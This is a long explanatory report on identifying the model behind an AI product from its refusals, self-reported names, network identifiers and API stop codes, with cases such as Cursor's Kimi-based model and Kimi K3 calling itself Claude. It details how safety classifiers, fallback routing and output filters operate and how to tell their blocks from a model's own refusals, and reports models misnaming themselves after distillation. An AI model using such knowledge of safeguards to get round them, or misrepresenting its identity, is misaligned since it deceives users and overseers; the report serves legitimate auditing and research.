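# Identifying the AI model behind a product from its refusals

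## How an AI product is built and where its refusals come from

A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots, writing assistants and customer-service tools run on such models, but many companies that sell these products did not train the model themselves. They rent one from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or download one whose weights (the numbers that training produces) are public, and sell the product under their own name. In this report, the vendor is the company that makes or serves the model, the operator is the company that builds the product, and the underlying model is the model the product runs on, whatever the product is called.

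Operators often don't disclose which model they use. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) lists some ordinary reasons: freedom to upgrade, room to customize, and less exposure to attacks that work on one particular model. An outsider can still try to identify the model by studying what the product writes. Refusals are a promising place to start because models differ in what they decline and how they word it. But a product has several parts besides the model, and a refusal can come from any of them.

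### One request, six places to stop it

Imagine a study app for chemistry students, and a student who asks it how nerve agents act on the body.

The app first puts the operator's instructions, known as the system prompt, in front of the student's message. If those instructions limit the app to the school syllabus, the model may decline a question that it would answer elsewhere. Operators can add refusals freely, but they can remove only some of them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, tells the model to obey users and developers except in certain categories that require a refusal or a safe partial answer. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which no operator can switch off, from defaults, which an operator can change.

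Next, a separate system called an input filter, which is one form of guardrail, checks the request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes filters that are smaller AI systems, called classifiers, which look for risky biology requests and harmful outputs. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text the student didn't write can trigger them.

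When a filter fires, it may end the conversation or hand the request to a router, which picks a different model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, falls back to the less capable Opus 5 on sensitive toxicology questions. In Anthropic's own apps, the user sees a notice. An operator who buys the model through Anthropic's programming interface (API) has to set up the fallback, or the request stops. *Fallbacks*, a manual page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, adds that Anthropic's automatic fallback does not work through the cloud platforms Bedrock, Vertex and Azure. Two apps built on the same model can therefore treat the nerve-agent question differently because their operators bought access in different places.

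Risky prompts are the ones that get rerouted, so a tester who uses them may measure the fallback model while ordinary users talk to the main one. Users may not see a notice when this happens. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic covertly limited the use of Claude Fable 5 for AI research when it released the model in June 2026. After a backlash, the company told Fortune that flagged requests would visibly fall back to another model.

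If the question reaches the model, the model may refuse because of its training. If it answers, an output filter may still block the answer. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails, describes the usual mechanism. The filter gives the answer a risk score, lets it through if the score is at or below a threshold, and otherwise returns nothing. Some products display text while the model is still writing, so a block can also cut an answer off halfway.

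Last, the operator's interface determines what the user sees. Anthropic's API returns the stop reason "refusal" for both a classifier block and the model's own refusal, with a separate field that names the classifier. The UK institute's software displays the same event as "content_filter". The study app might show neither label and instead print "Let's get back to chemistry!"

The access path is the whole route from the user to the model's weights, and any part of it can change while the model stays the same. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier for Fable 5 and cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Someone comparing the product's behavior in July and September could easily have concluded that the product was running a new model.

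### How a model learns to refuse

A base model, which has been trained only on raw text, does not reliably refuse requests, so the vendor trains it to do so afterwards. In supervised fine-tuning, the vendor collects prompts together with the answers it wants, then adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Most of the examples are ordinary questions with helpful answers, but some are dangerous requests answered with refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier experiments, reports that making about 5% of the examples refusals is often enough to produce safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts.

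Vendors then refine the habit with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and a grader scores them. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. Each category of risky prompt, such as illicit wrongdoing, has a written policy. For the fine-tuning stage, OpenAI showed a model the prompt along with the policy and recorded its reasoning and answer. It then removed the policy text and trained on the reasoning and answer, so that the model would learn to apply the policy without seeing it. In the reinforcement stage, the grader gave each answer a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward was *h* × *s*. A dangerous answer therefore gets no reward however useful it is, and a curt refusal, though safe, gets less than one that gives its reasons and offers something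 else.

OpenAI trained its earlier model o3 on an older scheme, under which it could only comply or refuse, and the difference shows in how it words its refusals. When asked in neutral terms for the electrical details of igniting a pyrotechnic charge, o3 answered in full, but it met a blunter version of the request with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." GPT-5 declined even the neutral version, explained why, pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a checklist. Both models come from OpenAI, so a refusal habit may distinguish generations of models but reveal little about which company made them.

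Refusals are even more likely to differ between vendors, because each vendor makes its own policy choices. In its account of its Spec, OpenAI concedes that what counts as "helpful and safe" depends on value judgments that intelligence alone does not settle. Anthropic may give its Claude models extra guidelines on matters such as medical advice and cybersecurity. Two companies are therefore unlikely to refuse exactly the same requests. OpenAI also says that its production models do not yet fully match its Spec, so a tester has to measure what a model does rather than rely on the written policies.

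The wording of the refusals in a model's training data also affects what it refuses. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained several small base models on the same 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, varying only how the refusals were written. They then tested for over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests, with questions that sound dangerous, like "how do I blow up a balloon?" Meta's Llama-3.1-8B complied with 39% of one set of these questions when the training refusals opened with a stock apology and then gave a reason, and with 71% when the apology was deleted and the reason kept. Its compliance with a standard set of harmful requests was 2% either way, but on a second set, deleting the apology raised it from 2% to 6%.

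The starting model matters too. With the same examples, including the apology, Mistral-7B complied with 49% of the harmless questions and Llama with 39%. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) found in three small models that the training method also changes how a model computes a refusal.

All this is good evidence that different training recipes produce different refusal habits, but weaker evidence that a habit can identify a vendor. Two vendors can train on the same public safety data. A company can also train its model on the outputs of another company's model, which is called distillation and can copy the habits along with the skills.

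### Four different questions

"Which model is this?" can mean several things, and the tests for them need different kinds of access.

| Question | Asked about the study app | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Which model answers the students? | The ability to query the app, and answers from known models for comparison |
| Verification | The company says it is GPT-5. Is it? | The ability to query the app, and a trusted source of the real GPT-5 |
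| Change detection | Is it the same as last month? | The ability to query the app now, and saved answers from last month |
| Lineage | Did someone build it from Llama? | Ideally the weights of both models; some methods need only queries |

A tester with black-box access can only send queries and read the replies, while a tester with white-box access has the model's weights. Grey-box access is in between. For example, the API might also return the probability the model assigned to each token. An outsider testing a commercial product nearly always has black-box access.

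Systems that identify the model behind a product compare the product's answers with those of known models. LLMmap, an early example, sends eight set questions. Li and colleagues instead write new questions to suit the product. With 27 candidate models and 18 system prompts, their method ranked the right model first 80.6% of the time.

Verification involves checking only one claim, but a dishonest seller can make it harder by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, write the resulting mixture of outputs as *Q* = (1 − *ε*)*P* + *εR*, where *P* stands for the outputs of the promised model, *R* for those of the cheaper one, and *ε* for the share of requests sent to the cheaper one. An honest seller has *ε* = 0, full model substitution is *ε* = 1, and anything in between is dilution. At *ε* = 0.3, seven in ten answers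 still come from the promised model, so the tester needs many more queries to detect the cheating than under full substitution.

Detecting a change in a service doesn't require knowing which model it runs. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, send 800 very short requests, repeat them every few hours, and test whether the distribution of answers has shifted. In trials they caught a swap of model family at the next check. But they also caught a change in the software running the model, and one alarm on a live service turned out to be a hardware switch after a machine failed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used token probabilities to monitor 189 services hourly for over four months. They deliberately count an edited system prompt as a change, which suits customers who want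 stable behavior but means an alarm doesn't prove that the model is new. Their method costs about 14 cents a year per service, but only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned the probabilities it needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only text and costs a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method.

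A model's lineage is the series of models it was derived from. Developers often fine-tune a public model for a special purpose, and the new model inherits weaknesses from its parent. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes a customer who pays a contractor to fine-tune a particular model and wants to check that the delivered model descends from it. Using the weights of both models, Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, separated true descendants from independent and distilled models without error on their small benchmarks. Behavior alone may not reveal whether a model is descended or distilled, since a distilled model acts like its teacher without sharing its weights. *Stemma* (2026) needs token scores from the suspected parent but only text from the suspected child. Using only queries, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model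 Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, found 80–90% of the derived models in a collection of over 600, and 90–95% of the matches they reported were correct. The largest of those models had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind most commercial products.

### The vocabulary of fingerprinting

A fingerprint is a measurable trait, or set of traits, that distinguishes one model from others. Fingerprinting is active when the tester chooses the questions, as when a researcher types test prompts into the study app. It is passive when the tester sees only output the model produced for someone else, such as a homework answer a student hands in. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) adds a harder case, blind fingerprinting, in which the tester sees only the effects of what the model did, such as the commands an AI attacker ran on a server. *Prompt2Fingerprint*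 (2026) uses "passive" differently, for any trait a model has naturally, regardless of who asks the questions.

In closed-set identification, the answer must be one of the listed candidates. Pasquini and colleagues mention a system that identified the right model family in 98% of sessions with a pool of seven models. If tested on an eighth, it would still have to pick one of the seven. Open-set identification allows the answer "none of these", which a tester needs if the study app might run on an unlisted model.

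A test of whether an app runs the model it claims can be wrong in two ways. In a false positive, the test flags an app that does run the claimed model, and the false positive rate is the share of such apps that it flags. In a false negative, the test passes an app that runs a different model, and the false negative rate is the share of those apps that it passes. When 30% of requests went to a substitute model, Zhang and colleagues detected the substitution 85% of the time on average, which is a false negative rate of 15%, with a false positive rate of 1.7%. Those figures cover only pairs of models that their method could already tell apart well enough.

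The meaning of "false positive" depends on how the researchers set up the test. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, treat the test as accepting or rejecting a claim of identity, so they count wrongly rejecting an honest app's claim as a miss. Zhang and colleagues would call the same error a false positive. Anyone comparing error rates between papers has to check which definition each paper uses.

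Liu and colleagues also distinguish a fingerprint, which a model has as a by-product of its design and training, from a watermark, which someone adds on purpose, for instance by training the model to give an odd reply to a secret phrase. Usage is inconsistent here too. Some papers call the secret-phrase method "instructional fingerprinting", and *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) separates the terms by purpose, using fingerprinting for checking a model's identity and watermarking for tracing its text. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, refusal habits are a fingerprint. An outsider can look for them without the vendor's cooperation or a secret key, but a match is only probabilistic and lacks the stronger guarantees that a keyed watermark can offer.

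## What the product says about itself

The easiest way to find out which model a product runs on is to ask it. A tester can also look for a model's name in the data the product sends over the network, or for a refusal that cites a particular company's rules. These checks are quick and sometimes work. But a model learns what to call itself the same way it learns to produce any other text, so it can learn the wrong name.

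### The identifier in Cursor's traffic

Cursor is a code editor with AI built in. On March 19, 2026, the company launched Composer 2, a model it described as "frontier-level" at coding. In the launch post, Cursor credited the improvement over the previous version to "our first continued pretraining run", which means further training of an existing model. The blog post *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2* points out that Cursor didn't name that existing model. It also notes that Cursor's charts compared Composer 2 with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 but left out Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

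A developer who posts as Fynn worked out why within hours. According to VentureBeat (2026), Fynn set up a debug proxy, a program that records what an app sends to the internet, and routed Cursor's traffic through it. The outgoing request contained the ID of the model:

`accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`

Anysphere makes Cursor, and "kimi-k2p5" is Kimi K2.5. Fynn read "rl" as reinforcement learning. "0317" looks like a date, two days before the launch, and "fast" fits the faster variant that Cursor ships by default.

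Cursor confirmed the connection the same day. Lee Robinson, its vice president of developer education, said that about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor's own training. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports this as a quarter of the "pretraining", which would be a different quantity, but VentureBeat and eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) both report it as compute. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base". Moonshot said that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, as part of an authorized commercial partnership, though VentureBeat suggests Cursor may not have met the license's attribution requirement at first.

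An identifier like this is strong evidence because the software uses it to select a model. A company that advertises a model as its own also has no obvious reason to put another company's name in the identifier. But operators can choose their own labels. "At least rename the model ID," Fynn wrote, and if Cursor had done that, the intercepted request would have revealed very little. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for Composer 1.5, and it soon did the same for Composer 2. Many other products call the model from the operator's own server, where a user can't intercept the request.

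The identifier settled the matter in public, rather than Composer 2's behavior. (The Decoder credits Moonshot employees who examined the model, while VentureBeat credits Fynn.) Identifying the model from its behavior would have been harder, because Cursor had done so much further training that, as The Decoder notes, Composer 2's benchmark results differed from those of the original Kimi K2.5. A tester who compared the two models' refusals might have found a poor match and wrongly concluded that Composer 2 wasn't built on Kimi K2.5.

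### Asking a model its name

Most products don't leak an identifier, so testers often ask "Who are you?" Many models sometimes answer incorrectly, even when no operator instructions affect the answer.

*Who do LLMs self-identify as* (2026) asked 190 models eight short questions of this kind, in eight languages, five times each. The survey first ruled out hidden system prompts by counting tokens, since a company that serves a model may add "You are a helpful assistant named..." to every request. A message of just "hi" should come to no more than about ten tokens, including formatting, so a higher count means that someone has added text. An earlier survey of 102 models, *Some models don't identify with their official name*, left out 25 others because every available provider added hidden text.

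About 60% of the 190 models gave a wrong name at least once, but each model answered 320 times, and the median model was wrong in less than 1% of its answers. About 8% of all answers were wrong. Errors were least common in English and most common in Japanese.

Some models tend to give the same wrong name when they misidentify themselves. When Kimi K2 and K2.5 gave a wrong name, it was Claude 95–100% of the time. In the earlier survey, K2.5 named another model in 39% of its answers. Perceptron Mk1 was wrong 88% of the time, but its errors were spread over more than a dozen names. A consistent error can help identify a model, so if an unbranded product calls itself Claude in some answers and something else in others, Kimi is a candidate.

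Whether a model names itself correctly also depends on the language, the version and the provider. The earlier survey found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, when asked in Chinese, called itself ChatGPT on one prompt and DeepSeek on another. But in the *Data Explorer* from ZenMux, a marketplace for models, the same model was always right in Chinese but wrong in about 16% of its French answers. In the same data, Claude Opus 4.8 named itself correctly only 67.3% of the time in simplified Chinese, while its successor, Opus 5.5, was right every time in all ten languages. The 190-model survey found that Opus 4.8 made significantly more errors through Google's cloud than through Anthropic's own API.

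Leading questions are even less reliable. The same survey asked models "Are you X?" about ten real models and three invented ones, to see how often they would say yes to any name. They most widely accepted Qwen, Alibaba's model family, followed by Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Almost none accepted Mistral or Llama.

### Kimi K3 calls itself Claude

Moonshot launched a larger model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, and users soon reported that it was introducing itself as Claude. Benji Berczi and Kyuhee Kim tested this on July 17 by asking K3 ten times who it was, with an empty system prompt (*Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, 2026). It answered Kimi six times and Claude four times.

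Ten answers are too few to estimate the rate precisely, since four out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 17% to 69%. The later change is clearer. In a retest on July 20, K3 called itself Kimi ten times out of ten, and it never claimed to be Claude in 40 answers across four test conditions. The testers suspect that Moonshot fixed something on its servers. Someone testing K3 could therefore have reached opposite conclusions on Friday and Monday, which is a good reason to save dated transcripts.

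Another test checked whether models would accept a false identity. Seven models were asked who they were after a line such as "You are Claude" was added to the system prompt. Of the 38 combinations of model and false name, 29 produced the false name at least 90% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted "you are Kimi" ten times out of ten. Models also changed their stated training cutoff to fit the new name.

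The exceptions look like the result of deliberate training. RedUSERS's *Kimi ya no se presenta como Claude* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma rejected the name ChatGPT every time but accepted Claude every time. Qwen rejected DeepSeek every time, accepted ChatGPT in two of ten tries and accepted Claude in all ten. Berczi and Kim suggest that developers train their models not to say "I am ChatGPT" because it has been a common embarrassment. If so, a model that accepts "Claude" more readily than "ChatGPT" may not have been trained to reject "Claude". Oddly, K3 resisted false names more than any other model, and it accepted even "Claude" only five times out of ten.

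### Does a false name change what a model refuses?

If one line in a system prompt can change what a model declines, it can also change the model's refusal profile, which is the list of its refusal rates over a fixed set of prompts. For someone who wants to identify a model by its refusals, this effect matters more than the name itself.

Berczi and Kim asked questions on six topics that are politically sensitive in China, with 48 answers for each model and identity. The Western models gave uncensored answers more than 95% of the time, whatever name they had been assigned. The three Chinese models behaved very differently from one another:

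| Model | Uncensored answers as itself | Told "You are Claude" | Where the censorship seems to sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 17% | 85% | In the model, but easily loosened |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 0% | In the model, and fixed |
| Kimi K3 | 0% | 0% | Mostly in Moonshot's API |

GLM seems to censor its answers more or less depending on where the prompt says its developer is based. It gave uncensored answers 62–81% of the time when the prompt described the developer as a Western lab, and 27% of the time when the prompt placed the developer in Beijing. An operator who gives a GLM product a false name, perhaps only for branding, could therefore make it look like a Western model on this kind of question.

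Moonshot's API returned an error for 40 of the 48 requests to Kimi before they reached the model. Only the requests about Xinjiang got through, and the model gave the Chinese government's official position. A company that ran Kimi's weights on its own machines wouldn't have Moonshot's filter, so its product might behave differently on the other five topics.

### Why a model gives the wrong name

There are at least four ways for a product to end up calling itself Claude without simply being Claude under another brand.

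**Distillation.** Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using about 24,000 accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training. Removing Claude's name from such data may not stop a model trained on it from calling itself Claude. In *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred*, Zhong (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 answer 1,000 everyday questions, deleted every example that mentioned a model or an AI company, and trained OLMo-3-32B, an open base model, on the rest. The trained model called itself Claude in 52.8% of answers to identity questions, compared with 2.8% after training on human answers to the same everyday questions.

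This is probably because the base model had already been trained on plenty of Claude's writing from the web, with the name attached, so when it learns to write like Claude, it also gives Claude's name. When Zhong had another model rewrite Claude's answers in "caveman" English, the effect nearly vanished in two of the three models tested. But style doesn't fully explain the effect. *Models inherit the writer, not who the writer was imitating* (2026) had models such as Gemini write answers in imitation of Claude or GPT, then trained other models on them. The trained models picked up some of the imitated style, but their claims to belong to the imitated family rose by only 0.3 percentage points. Their claims to belong to the family that had written the text stayed 17.7 points above the level after training on human answers.

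So a wrong name can be some evidence of whose text a model was trained on. It is weaker evidence of the version, because Zhong's models mostly output the names of older and more famous models in the teacher's family.

A model can also learn to identify itself as another model without distillation, because the web is full of chatbot output. OLMo-3's training text contains 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT. Before any further training, Zhong's OLMo model identified itself as GPT in 25.6% of answers, and after training on purely human answers it did so in 45.5%. When Claude calls itself DeepSeek in Chinese, web text is also a more plausible explanation than Anthropic having copied DeepSeek.

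Some evidence suggests that web text doesn't fully explain K3's claims to be Claude. Berczi and Kim describe a parallel study by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which Qwen and GPT models made no claims to be Claude in 48 answers each. When Greenblatt wrote the first words of K3's answer and let it continue, K3 produced dated identifiers such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", which real Claude models never give for themselves. That looks more like the result of training on records from Claude's API than on ordinary web pages. However, most of K3's claims came in response to one phrasing of the question, and its hidden reasoning resembled that of OpenAI's models more than Claude's. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3* (2026), concludes that distillation from Claude is clearly part of the explanation but nowhere near all of it.

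Most models will use almost any name that an operator gives them in the system prompt. Berczi and Kim left K3's system prompt empty, so they didn't tell it what name to use, but Moonshot might have added an instruction that did. When a finished product gives a name, a system prompt instruction is the first explanation to consider, because nearly all products have a system prompt and users normally can't see it.

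If a service secretly forwards some requests to Claude, then "I'm Claude" is true for those requests. Moonshot's alleged forwarding is covered in the later discussion of supply chains. K3's style suggests that not every request is forwarded. In one set of tests, 88% of Sonnet 4.6's answers contained phrases like "I want to be direct with you", compared with 11% of K3's. But 12% of GLM's answers also contained them, so the average can't show whether a small share of K3's answers came from somewhere else. Forwarding also doesn't explain the dated identifiers well, since the real Claude doesn't produce them.

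These explanations can be true at the same time, and an outsider who sees only the name has little basis for telling which ones apply. Zhong concludes that asking a model what it is gives weak evidence of distillation. The answer is even weaker evidence of which model is behind a product, because the product adds a prompt that those experiments left out.

### A refusal borrowed from OpenAI

In December 2023, a user posted a screenshot of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, declining a request because of "OpenAI's use case policy" (The Hindu, 2023). Taken literally, the refusal means that Grok was running on an OpenAI model. Some users suspected that xAI had copied OpenAI's code.

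Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, gave a different explanation, which the Daily Dot (2023) quotes in full. He wrote that the web is full of ChatGPT outputs and that xAI "accidentally picked up some of them" when it trained Grok on web data. He said that the problem was very rare, that xAI would make sure later versions didn't have it, and that "no OpenAI code was used to make Grok."

xAI had an obvious interest in the word "accidentally". Wccftech's *Why Is Elon Musk's Grok AI Regurgitating ChatGPT's Responses Verbatim* thought it most likely that the company had trained Grok extensively on GPT's answers. A single refusal can't decide between these accounts, since deliberate and accidental training could both produce it. But they agree on what matters for identification: the sentence came from OpenAI's model by way of training data, and Grok was still xAI's own model. Zhong's later experiments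 make this easy to believe, as they show how readily a model learns another company's name from text.

If the operator is careless, a refusal that cites a company's policy may well be better evidence than an answer to "Who are you?", because nobody asked for a name and the operator probably didn't plan the sentence. But either response could also come from training text borrowed from another model.

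### Refusals left in tweets and shop listings

The simplest form of passive fingerprinting uses refusals that someone has published by mistake, so the tester doesn't need to question the product.

Yang and Menczer's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) describes a Twitter search for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT used in many of its refusals at the time. The search found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts between October 2022 and April 2023. Yang and Menczer checked 100 of the accounts by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to humans sharing ChatGPT's answers, so counting every match as a bot would have been wrong for about three-quarters of the accounts.

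A second clue made the search useful. Some of the accounts that looked like bots kept linking to the same three suspicious websites, including fox8.news. Those links led the researchers to 1,140 accounts that followed one another, posted stolen photos and promoted cryptocurrency. They named the network "fox8".

The network's recent posts included 1,205 tweets that revealed the use of a language model. In 81.3% of them, the model declined to write something harmful or hateful. Another 12.3% came from requests it couldn't carry out, such as browsing Twitter. Yang and Menczer warn against concluding that the operator mostly wanted hateful posts, since harmful requests are the ones that produce refusals, and a harmless tweet by the same model wouldn't have revealed that a model wrote it.

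Because some of the tweets mentioned OpenAI, the researchers believed that the network used ChatGPT. That was a reasonable inference in early 2023, but it would be weaker today because so many models have learned from ChatGPT's text. Still, the refusals exposed accounts that other methods had missed, including Botometer, a standard bot detector that caught almost none of them. The researchers expected later operators to filter out refusals or to use models without safeguards, which wouldn't produce them.

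In January 2024, people also noticed Amazon listings whose titles were refusals. Tangermann's *Amazon Is Selling Products With AI-Generated Names* describes a dresser whose title began with an apology for not fulfilling a request. The AI Incident Database's *Proliferation of Products on Amazon Titled with ChatGPT Error Messages* collects five press reports, which also mention lawn chairs and religious texts. According to the OECD's *AI Refusal Messages Flood Amazon with Bizarre Product Listings* (2024), Amazon removed the titles and said it was improving its checks.

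A title like that is very good evidence that a seller pasted in a model's output without reading it, since hardly anyone would name a dresser that way on purpose, and fair evidence that the model was OpenAI's. It doesn't show which version the seller used, whether a model also wrote the rest of the listing, or anything about the AI systems that Amazon itself runs. Later examples are less reliable, because once a phrase has been publicized as a joke, people start typing it themselves. One of the collected reports, from The Verge, invited readers to search other sites for the phrase as a game.

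### Ranking the clues

A clue is stronger evidence for one model if other models are less likely to produce it. Suppose a tester wants to know whether an unnamed service runs on Claude or Kimi K3. In ZenMux's data, every Claude model named itself correctly in English, while K3 called itself Claude in 40% of answers on July 17. One "I'm Claude" is therefore only 2.5 times as likely from Claude as from K3 (1 ÷ 0.4). Ten in a row would be almost 10,000 times as likely (2.5 to the tenth power) if the answers were independent, but a single line in the system prompt could produce all ten from either model, and asking more questions wouldn't rule that out.

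The ranking below runs from the strongest clue to the weakest.

| | Clue | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The operator admits which model it used | The admission goes against its interest, and the vendor can confirm it, as Moonshot did |
| 2 | A model identifier in network traffic | The software uses it to choose a model, but the operator can rename it |
| 3 | Many refusals in one operator's published text that cite the same company | They show a regular habit and are hard to explain without a language model, but the model may have learned the wording from another |
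| 4 | The same name, unprompted, in many phrasings and languages, with no sign of a hidden prompt | This rules out a random slip, but not training on another model's text |
| 5 | One refusal that cites a company's policy | Nobody asked for the name, but Grok produced one without being OpenAI's model |
| 6 | One answer to "Who are you?" | A line in the system prompt can change it, and so can the language or the date |
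| 7 | A "yes" to "Are you Claude?" | The question supplies the name, and some models agree to names that aren't theirs |

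## Telling a model's refusal from a filter's

A refusal can help identify a model only if the model wrote it, and many refusals come from elsewhere. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models with 7,664 prompts from public refusal tests and used the technical data in each reply to identify the source of each refusal. Claude Opus 5 wrote 790 refusals, and Anthropic's input filter stopped another 794 requests, so about half of the apparent Opus 5 refusals came from a separate system. The same filter stopped no requests to Claude Haiku 4.5.

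A filter's refusal is evidence about the filter. It can still help identify the model if only one vendor uses that filter, but an operator can often put the same filter in front of many models. For this reason, *RefusalBench* (2026) attributes the refusals it measured to the access path and not to the model's weights.

### Signs on the screen

Most outsiders see only the text a product displays. Some features of that text suggest a filter, though all of them can have other causes.

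An output filter can interrupt a model mid-sentence, while a model that declines usually finishes the sentence. But Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists several other reasons for a truncated answer. The model may have reached the operator's length limit, run out of room for the conversation, or produced a phrase that the operator's software uses as a stop signal. A limit is the more likely cause if long answers on any subject break off at about the same length, and a filter is more likely if answers break off when they reach a particular topic.

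**An empty reply** can be a sign of a filter, but it doesn't prove that one acted. In *GMP* (2026), OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B often refused to classify offensive material, usually by returning nothing, and the paper attributes this to the models' own safety training. Claude sometimes returns nothing because it treats its turn as finished, typically after using a tool. Network errors also leave gaps. In the *EnigmaForge* benchmark (2026), 157 of 600 requests to Kimi K3 failed in transmission and none hit a content filter. One product can also return both empty and non-empty replies marked as refusals. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), 305 answers to one set of medical questions were marked as refusals, of which 266 had no text and 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning.

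If a product refuses unrelated requests with the same sentence, the refusal may come from a filter. Most filters only sort text into allowed and blocked, so someone has to write the message in advance. Operators set the message for the guardrails sold by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and its *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* explains that these can run with any text model. Anthropic's API originally supplied no message after a filter block, and Anthropic told operators to write their own. In neither case did the model write the message that users saw. But models can be repetitive too. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected 144 refusals in which GPT-4o gave no reason, and 72% of them were identical. A refusal that picks up a detail of the question is more likely to be the model's own, because a message written in advance can't do that.

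**An unusually fast reply** may come from a filter, which can decline before the model starts writing. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a filter that takes 36 milliseconds per check on average. The average answer in its tests was 160 tokens long, which would take two seconds to write at 80 tokens per second. But a ten-token refusal from the model would take an eighth of a second at the same speed, so a tester should compare a refusal's speed with that of the product's shortest ordinary answers, such as a one-word reply to a harmless question.

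Filters can also slow a product down. OpenAI runs extra checks on some cybersecurity and biology requests to certain GPT-5.6 models, and the user has to wait for them to finish. If many recent requests from an account look risky, the checks may temporarily apply to all of its requests. Testing refusals could therefore slow down later, harmless requests from the same account.

An error or stop code is the best sign of whether the model or a filter refused, but the tester has to see the vendor's raw reply. Testers can see it when they buy API access through a reseller, or when a product passes the reply to the user's browser without removing the codes. Codes are also useful for collecting refusals from known models for comparison, since testers using the official API can usually use them to separate the model's refusals from the filter's.

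### What Anthropic's codes reveal

Every successful reply from Anthropic's API has a stop reason, a short label that records why the text ended. "end_turn", the most common one, means that the model finished normally. Since Claude 4, the API has returned "refusal" when a safety classifier stops a request or an answer. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three cases:

| What declined | What the API returns |
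|---|---|
| A safety classifier | A successful reply with the stop reason "refusal" |
| A check on the format or copyright status of the input | An error with code 400 |
| The model itself | Ordinary text |

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* still showed the stop reason without an explanation. Anthropic has since added a field that can name the policy area. *Refusals and fallback* lists five values: "cyber", "bio", "frontier_llm" for help with building competing AI models, "reasoning_extraction" for attempts to make the model reproduce its internal reasoning, and "general_harms" for the rest. The field can also be empty.

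A named category is good evidence that a classifier acted. A "refusal" stop reason alone is weaker evidence. The table lists the model's own refusals as ordinary text, but according to Anthropic's Fable 5 billing guide, they can also have this stop reason.

These codes can identify the vendor even when an operator rents Claude from another company. AWS documents the same stop reason and category field for Fable 5 on its Bedrock platform. But software between the vendor and the tester may change the labels. UK AISI's software uses the label "content_filter", which is also Microsoft's term, so a tester who saw only that label might suspect the wrong company.

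Anthropic adjusts its filters to each model, so the pattern of blocks can also help tell its models apart. In *EnigmaForge*, filters blocked 585 of 600 requests to Claude Fable 5.1, compared with 206 for Fable 5, 176 for Opus 5 and 155 for Sonnet 5. Haiku 4.5 did not have this problem. Fable 5.1 scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 questions that got through, so the questions weren't too hard for it. If a product built on an unidentified Claude model blocked nearly all of these questions, Fable 5.1 would be a much better guess than Haiku 4.5. The guess would need up-to-date reference data, though, because Anthropic retrains its filters between model releases.

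### When a refusal brings in a second model

If an operator sets up a fallback for declined requests, the API can choose the replacement model based on the policy category. The operator can instead list up to three models to try in order, or have its own software send the request again. The API's reply includes the name of the model that answered, but the operator doesn't have to show it to the user.

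A product can use two models, and a test question may itself cause the switch from one to the other. If the classifier interrupts an answer that is already being displayed, the second model continues from the unfinished text, so a single answer can contain text from both models. If the product waits for the complete answer before displaying it, the API drops the unfinished part and the second model starts again.

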